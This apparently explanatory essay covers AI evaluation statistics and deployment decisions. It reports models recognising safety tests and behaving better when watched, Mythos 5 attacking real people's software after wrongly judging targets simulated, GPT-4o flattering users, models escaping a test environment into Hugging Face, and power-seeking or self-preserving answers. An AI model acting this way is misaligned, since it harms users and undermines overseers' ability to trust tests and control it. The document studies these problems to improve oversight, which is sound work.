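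*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 136 problems with four versions each, making 544 questions. Kelly and colleagues ran every question six times on 18 models and used the results to estimate how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each version of a problem four times.

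The five best models got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single try, but averaged only 86% on the 16-answer measure. The gap was larger for weaker models. The last column below shows what the single-try score would imply if all 16 answers were independent:

| | Single try | All 16 answers right | If answers were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
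| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

The models score higher than they would if their failures were independent, because the failures cluster on certain questions. Astra gets 97.8% right on one try and 97.5% right four times out of four, so it fails nearly the same questions every time. Consistent failures are easier to deal with, since a firm can find them by testing each case once and then keep those cases away from the model. Across all the models, though, only about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always failed, and the rest came from questions that it sometimes got right.

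The cheaper settings that many customers choose can make a model much less consistent. At low reasoning effort, Astra's single-try score falls by only 3 points, but its 16-answer score falls by 18. More reasoning doesn't help much with pictures. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned for longer, its 16-answer score rose by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3 points on vision questions. Visual perception errors made up about 73% of wrong answers.

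These figures don't estimate how often a model fails in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had answered wrongly while they were writing the benchmark. The comparison with people is also weaker than the benchmark's name suggests. People working without tools answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, fewer than the best models did, and nobody asked them to answer four versions of each question four times each. The results do show that two models that score within a few points of each other on a single try can differ greatly on jobs that require consistency.

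### Forecasting from the worst cases

A test that records only passes and failures loses information about rare failures. A request that got a safe answer might have had a 1% chance of getting a harmful one, or a one-in-a-billion chance. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate this chance for every request in a small test, then use the ten highest estimates to forecast the highest chance among many more requests.

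The forecast relies on a regularity in the extremes. If *p*ₙ is the chance of a harmful answer to the worst of *n* requests, then approximately

$$-\ln p_n = c\,n^{-\beta}$$

where the researchers estimate the constants *c* and β from the ten highest values. Each tenfold increase in the number of requests therefore shrinks −ln *p*ₙ by the same factor. Suppose the worst request in 100 has a 0.01% chance of a harmful answer and the worst in 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. The logarithm has shrunk from 9.2 to 6.9, or to three-quarters. Continuing the pattern gives 0.6% for the worst of 10,000 requests, 2% for the worst of 100,000, and 5% for the worst of a million. A developer could have seen 1,000 safe answers and still have good reason to expect trouble.

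Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models from 2024, with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% over all the test sizes they tried. A factor of ten is a wide margin, since the true value for a forecast of 1% could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. But their forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error here, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the requests instead of the extremes.

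The researchers also forecast how often different instructions from a business customer would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer under any instructions were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points for questions where no instructions in the small test had pushed that probability above 50%, which are the ones a developer most needs to forecast.

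The method assumes that later requests come from the same source as the test requests. An attacker who learns from each refusal breaks that assumption, and so do customers who find new uses for the model. Ten extreme values can also miss a type of request absent from the sample. Most of the experiments measured the chance that the model would write one specific harmful sentence. That chance is quick to calculate with access to the model's probabilities, but it leaves out other wordings. An outside evaluator without that access would have to send each request perhaps hundreds of times to estimate the chance.

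Requests that each look safe can also add up to a large risk. If 100,000 requests each have a 0.003% chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 95%.

### Recognising a test

Both the rule of three and these forecasts assume that the model behaves the same way in tests and in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, can break this assumption however large the test is. How much it distorts a result depends on two differences:

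$$\text{gap} = (s_{\text{test}} - s_{\text{use}})\,(m_{\text{unsuspecting}} - m_{\text{suspecting}})$$

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of runs when it suspects a test and 30% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 90% of test runs and 10% of real ones, evaluators will measure a misbehavior rate of 7.5%, while users will experience 27.5%. The gap disappears if the model suspects a test equally often in both settings, or if its suspicion doesn't change how often it misbehaves.

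There is plenty of evidence that models suspect they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on the institute's pre-release tests of models. In 96% of runs in one such test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026) reports that Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, found that the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can tell when they are in a safety test.

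The 96% covers only the test side of the formula. Considering that there might be a test is also weaker than concluding that there is one, and a model that considers this just as often in ordinary use isn't really recognising tests. But suspicion may be most common in the tests that matter most. Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the rate was much higher in scenarios about resisting shutdown or working with little supervision.

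Reading a model's written reasoning isn't enough to tell whether it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic described evaluation awareness in Mythos 5 as "significant, and not always verbalized". Written reasoning may also become less useful for this. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the institute's article, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let people oversee models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

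### Acting on the suspicion

The evidence that suspicion changes behaviour is weaker and more mixed. Anthropic looks for this effect with tools that read a model's internal state. An investigator reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that the model's awareness of being tested is connected to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, but objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how large the effect on behaviour was, or whether it made the model look better or worse.

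Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Anthropic nonetheless rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low. It added that the model's outputs mention a suspected test more often than those of other recent Claude models, which makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The warning is fair, but it doesn't give the size or direction of the effect, so a reader can't tell how much to discount the rating.

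A small experiment suggests how much a model's behaviour can change when it is told it is being tested. peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) tested two Claude models in an environment that tempts them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and chose this prompt change because it had seemed the most telling in earlier tests, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere.

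OpenAI found a gap in the other direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared agents' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use, such as how to respond to a warning or a restriction. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose of the test raised its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose lowered the rate.

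The two experiments may be compatible, because peralice's added line revealed both that there was a benchmark and what it measured. If so, a model's guess about what the evaluator wants matters more than whether it suspects a test. A wrong guess can make a safe model look unsafe. But the difference Hsu and Arnesen found between tests and real use could have other causes, such as harder decisions in the tests.

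A model that wrongly guesses its targets are simulated can endanger real people. In July 2026, during one of the UK institute's hacking tests, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into software belonging to real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

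Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model believes it is in a simulation. Good behaviour under the same belief deserves less weight, since it may not continue outside the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the cause was better training or awareness of the test. Results from the same test can't settle this, because either cause would lower the rate of bad behaviour.

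### Making a test resemble real use

The most direct remedy is to use real requests. A developer can take conversations that people had with an earlier model, remove identifying details, cut each conversation off before a reply, and have the new model write that reply. These requests have the spelling mistakes, missing details and dull subjects that invented scenarios often lack. They can also provide the sample that Jones and colleagues' method needs.

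Replaying old conversations has limits. The new model continues a conversation that its predecessor shaped, so the test misses failures that build up over several of the new model's replies. Old conversations also don't include the requests that people will make once they discover what the new model can do. Removing personal details may leave gaps or odd names that make the conversation look like a test. Rare failures are still hard to find, because even 100,000 replays without a failure are consistent with a rate of 30 failures in a million. Outside evaluators rarely have such conversations, although a firm can use its own records if its privacy rules allow it.

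Agents are harder to test this way because their actions have real effects. An evaluator can't safely let a new model resend last month's emails, so software has to imitate the mail server, and a strange response from that software may reveal the test to the model. Evaluators have had some success simulating coding sessions. Several models from 2025 did little better than chance when asked to tell one set of simulated sessions from real ones. Newer models may be better at this, and a model that can't tell the sessions apart when asked may still behave differently in the simulated ones.

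An evaluator can also measure how suspecting a test changes a model's behavior by running the same tasks with and without a statement that they are a test. This takes little effort, but it can underestimate the effect. If a model already suspects a test in 96% of runs without the statement, the two sets of results will look alike even if the model would behave very differently when it suspected nothing. Checking for this requires a comparison with decisions the model makes in real use, which OpenAI has begun to track.

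## Making the deployment decision

Comparisons with real use can narrow these uncertainties, but someone has to decide while some remain. Evaluation guidance mostly doesn't cover that decision. NAAIMES excludes the interpretation of results from its guidance. NIST's January 2026 draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results, and NIST acknowledges that such tests can't meet every objective.

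A decision-maker can still work in a fixed order. Before any testing, they write down what the model will do and the highest failure rate they will accept, and turn that rate into a pass mark. After the test, they check whether the unfavourable end of the interval is within the limit, rather than the score itself. They then adjust for differences between the test and the job. The result may justify a full release, a narrower use, a staged release, more testing or a refusal.

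### How costs set the limit

Suppose a retailer wants an AI assistant to answer customers' questions about orders, returns and bills. The retailer first has to decide whether staff will check the answers. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that an agent that is right 90% of the time may be good enough to help a person but not to work alone. It gives the example of aviation, where the reliability a system must demonstrate depends on the consequences of its failure.

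If the assistant will work alone, the limit depends on what right and wrong answers are worth. Let *b* be the saving from a right answer, *c* the cost of a wrong one, and *r* the error rate. The average gain per question is

$$(1-r)\,b - r\,c = b - r\,(b+c)$$

which is above zero only if *r* is below b/(b + c). If a right answer saves $4 and a wrong one costs $196 in refunds, staff time and lost customers, the limit is 4/200, or 2%. If customers could easily spot and correct the errors, so that each cost only $36, the limit would be 10%.

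An average cost hides the worst errors, such as giving one customer another customer's address. That is far more serious than quoting the wrong delivery date, so its rate needs a separate, much lower limit. By the rule of three, even 2,000 tests without such a leak would show only that the rate is probably below 0.15%. The retailer would do better to block the assistant's access to other customers' records than to rely on a test.

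The retailer should set these limits before it sees any results. Otherwise, a team that measures 2.3% after months of work will find it easy to believe that 2.5% was always acceptable.

### Twelve errors in 1,000

The retailer draws 1,000 recent questions at random, and the assistant gets 12 wrong. The measured error rate of 1.2% is well under the 2% limit, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 0.7% to 2.1%. Because the upper end is above the limit, the assistant doesn't pass. It may still be good enough, but 1,000 questions aren't enough to show it.

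The retailer then tests the assistant on another 1,000 questions and finds 12 more errors. With 24 errors in 2,000 questions, the measured rate is still 1.2%, but the interval narrows to 0.8% to 1.8%, and the assistant passes.

The retailer could have calculated the pass mark in advance. The upper end of the Wilson interval is within the limit *r* as long as the number of errors in *n* questions is no more than

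$$n\left(r - 1.96\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}}\right)$$

For a 2% limit, this gives the following pass marks:

| Questions | Most errors that still pass | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 11 | 46% |
| 2,000 | 27 | 77% |
| 5,000 | 80 | Over 99% |

A small test will usually reject a good assistant. A retailer that can test an assistant on only 500 questions should know before it starts that the most likely outcome is "not proven".

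Adding questions after a failed test also gives a bad assistant a second chance to pass by luck. An assistant with a true rate of exactly 2% has about a 2% chance of passing the 1,000-question test, and about a 3% chance if the retailer adds another 1,000 questions after a failure. One planned extension does little harm, but adding questions until the assistant passes would defeat the purpose of the pass mark.

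How sure the retailer needs to be also depends on costs. If *P* is the probability that the true rate is over the limit, releasing is the better choice when

$$P \times \text{harm of a wrongful release} \;<\; (1-P) \times \text{harm of a wrongful delay}$$

Requiring the whole 95% interval to be under the limit means releasing only if *P* is below roughly 2.5%. That makes sense if a wrongful release does about 39 times as much harm as a wrongful delay. After 12 errors in 1,000, *P* is about 4%, assuming every error rate seemed equally likely beforehand. A retailer that can switch the assistant off within an hour might put the harm ratio at ten, and it could reasonably release after the first 1,000 questions, provided it had also chosen that ratio before the test.

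### A harder mix of questions

Suppose 1,600 of the 2,000 test questions were routine and 400 were billing disputes. The assistant got 8 routine questions wrong (0.5%) and 16 disputes wrong (4%). The retailer is about to change its prices and expects disputes to rise from 20% of questions to 40%. Reweighting the results for this mix gives an error rate of 0.6 × 0.5% + 0.4 × 4% = 1.9%, with an interval of about 1% to 3%. The assistant no longer passes, even though its answers are the same. It passes only if disputes make up less than about a quarter of the questions.

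The retailer could instead use the assistant only for routine questions, where the interval goes no higher than about 1%, and send disputes to staff. This works only if the retailer can reliably tell routine questions from disputes when they arrive. It should also define the groups before the test, because a team that searches the results afterwards can nearly always find some group in which the model did well.

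When the interval includes the limit, as it does here, more testing or a staged release may show whether the true error rate is within the limit. When the whole interval is above the limit, as with 40 errors in 1,000 (about 3% to 5%), the retailer should reject the assistant or ask for a better one.

A staged release often costs less than waiting. If an assistant with error rate *r* gains the retailer $4 − $200*r* per question, a 1.2% error rate gains $1.60 a question and a 3% rate loses $2. With 100,000 questions a month, a month's delay would forgo $160,000 if the error rate is 1.2%, and a full release would lose $200,000 a month if it is 3%. Giving the assistant a random 5% of the questions limits that loss to $10,000 a month. It also gives staff a representative sample of 5,000 real questions to grade. The 5% has to be random because customers who volunteer to try an AI assistant may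 ask different questions from everyone else.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Choosing a pass mark doesn't help with a fault that nobody measures. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, reinforced their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

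OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before the launch. The company tested the model's mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and ran safety tests aimed mostly at malicious users. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with other users'. These results generally looked good. Some expert testers who had talked with the model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the favourable results and the testers' unease, and it launched the update.

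The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that rewarded the model in training, and OpenAI believes this helped make the model too agreeable. The A/B test relied partly on the same kind of rating. If people like being flattered, a flattering model will do well in both training and the test. OpenAI also thinks that several changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, may have caused the problem in combination.

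The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the restoration took about 24 hours.

OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat issues such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is indirect measurements or testers' impressions. It planned to let volunteers try a model before launch in some cases.

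Testers' unease is a good reason to delay a release for a few days and write a test for the suspected fault. Sycophancy is fairly easy to test once someone has named it, for example by checking whether the model praises a plainly bad plan. But unease shouldn't always block a release. A company that stopped for every vague worry might never release anything, and OpenAI doesn't report how often testers felt uneasy about models that turned out to be fine.

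### What companies do when they can't rule out a danger

The largest developers have written policies for more severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons. From October 2024, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required stronger safeguards if a model reached a dangerous level of ability, or if Anthropic had not shown that the model was far enough below that level. As with the retailer's rule, a result must be below the limit by a sufficient margin to pass.

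Anthropic applied the rule to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had concluded that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the stronger safeguards, but it could not yet conclude the same about Opus 4, so it released the model with them. The safeguards included classifiers (separate programs that check requests and answers for dangerous weapons information) and more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model. Anthropic said it might remove the safeguards if further tests showed that the model didn't need them. The classifiers used extra computing power and could sometimes block legitimate questions, but these drawbacks were small compared with those of withholding the model.

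By February 2026, Anthropic (2026) had found its thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

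Anthropic then rewrote the policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company had previously promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Under the current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it instead publishes a risk report every three to six months and explains whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and a designated safety officer make the decision. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model to develop stronger safety arguments only if it has a clear lead over its competitors. If all of its competitors have strong safety measures, it promises to match them. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

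The new policy is more accurate about what the tests can establish, but it leaves much more to judgement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues in graded terms. For example, it considers it "somewhat unlikely" that training gave certain models hidden and pervasive bad goals. It lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Readers can examine such an argument, but unlike the retailer, they have no pass mark to check it against.

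OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, while one with "Critical" capability could open new ones. The framework requires OpenAI to sufficiently reduce the risks of a High model before deploying it, and a Critical model also requires safeguards during development.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that it stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and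 put its largest planned training run on hold. The monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after the first announcement.

Google DeepMind also adopted a broadly similar framework soon after Anthropic's first policy, according to Anthropic. When Anthropic and OpenAI could not rule out a danger, each strengthened its safeguards and then released the model. Whether this is cautious enough depends on how well the safeguards work, which is uncertain.

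Both companies also let their competitors' behaviour influence the decision. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. The reasoning is that withholding a model prevents less harm when people can get the same help elsewhere. That is true, but each company could use the other's release to justify its own.

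The frameworks share a weakness with the GPT-4o tests. thezvi objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI's framework applies only to specific, named and measurable dangers, and sycophancy was not one of them.

### Testing by governments

Government testers have less reason than a developer to interpret a doubtful result favourably. PYMNTS reports that interest in independent tests before release grew after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. When OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra, it said it would have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model.

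Anthropic has gone further by working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have access similar to an employee's. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence calls for similar steps across the industry. He also proposes legislation on risk assessment, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. Anthropic's commitment is voluntary, and a developer that can choose whether to admit testers has some influence over how much they see.

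Laws in California and New York, and the code of practice under the EU AI Act, have begun to require leading developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. This is a much weaker requirement than passing an outside test. A government's hacking test wouldn't help the retailer either, because its assistant could pass and still give customers the wrong refund.

### Waiting for evidence or starting small

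People who favour delay argue that a company can't undo some harms. It can restore an old version of a chatbot in a day, but it can't recall a model whose parameters anyone can download, or reverse an attack the model helped with. Early users also bear the risk of an experiment they may not know about. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI acknowledged that many people relied on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

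This view has gained ground among developers. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that in late November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Amodei still thinks halting AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but he wants the industry to slow down.

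The argument against waiting is that delay also harms people, because they go without something useful, and that it may not produce the missing evidence. Anthropic's laboratory trial is an example. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on three workshops and 87 papers, adds that tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings that can't reproduce the variety of real use. Some faults appear only when many different people use a model for their own purposes.

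Anthropic also argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. This may be right, but it's a convenient argument for a company that wants to release a model. Anthropic partly recognises this problem, and requires both its board and an independent trust to approve the risk report if comparisons with competitors play a major role in a decision to go ahead.

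Much of the disagreement comes from people imagining different failures. Limited use works well for learning about failures that are common, visible and reversible, such as wrong answers about deliveries, but poorly for learning about rare disasters. A pilot of 5,000 questions without a disaster shows only that the rate is probably below 0.06%, and a disaster during the pilot may do as much damage as one after full release. Learning from use is therefore hardest to justify when a failure could be disastrous. In those cases, a developer can restrict access to people who have a reason to use the model carefully, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

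### What to monitor and when to withdraw

Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six areas: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service is reliable, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the rules, and its wider effects on people. They found few established methods for monitoring any of these. The retailer could start by grading a random sample of answers each week, tracking the share of customers who ask for a person after talking to the assistant, and recording complaints and attempted misuse.

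The retailer should decide in advance what would make it withdraw the assistant. Suppose staff grade 500 answers a week, and the retailer withdraws the assistant if 13 or more are wrong. If the true error rate stays at 1.2%, this will happen by chance about once in two years. If the rate rises to 4%, the retailer has a 96% chance of noticing in the first week. If it rises to 3%, the chance is 73% in any one week.

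Serious failures need a different rule, because waiting for a pattern would take too long. A single leak of a customer's personal data should be enough to switch the assistant off while someone investigates. OpenAI now has a similar rule for training and testing its most capable models. When its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the on-call teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Deciding this in advance helps because people are most likely to wait for more information when they are unsure.

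Someone on duty needs the authority to withdraw the assistant without calling a meeting, and the retailer should practise withdrawing it. OpenAI was able to roll back GPT-4o because it still had a working earlier version. The retailer's equivalent is its support staff. If it dismisses them in the first month, it will have nothing to go back to when the assistant fails.
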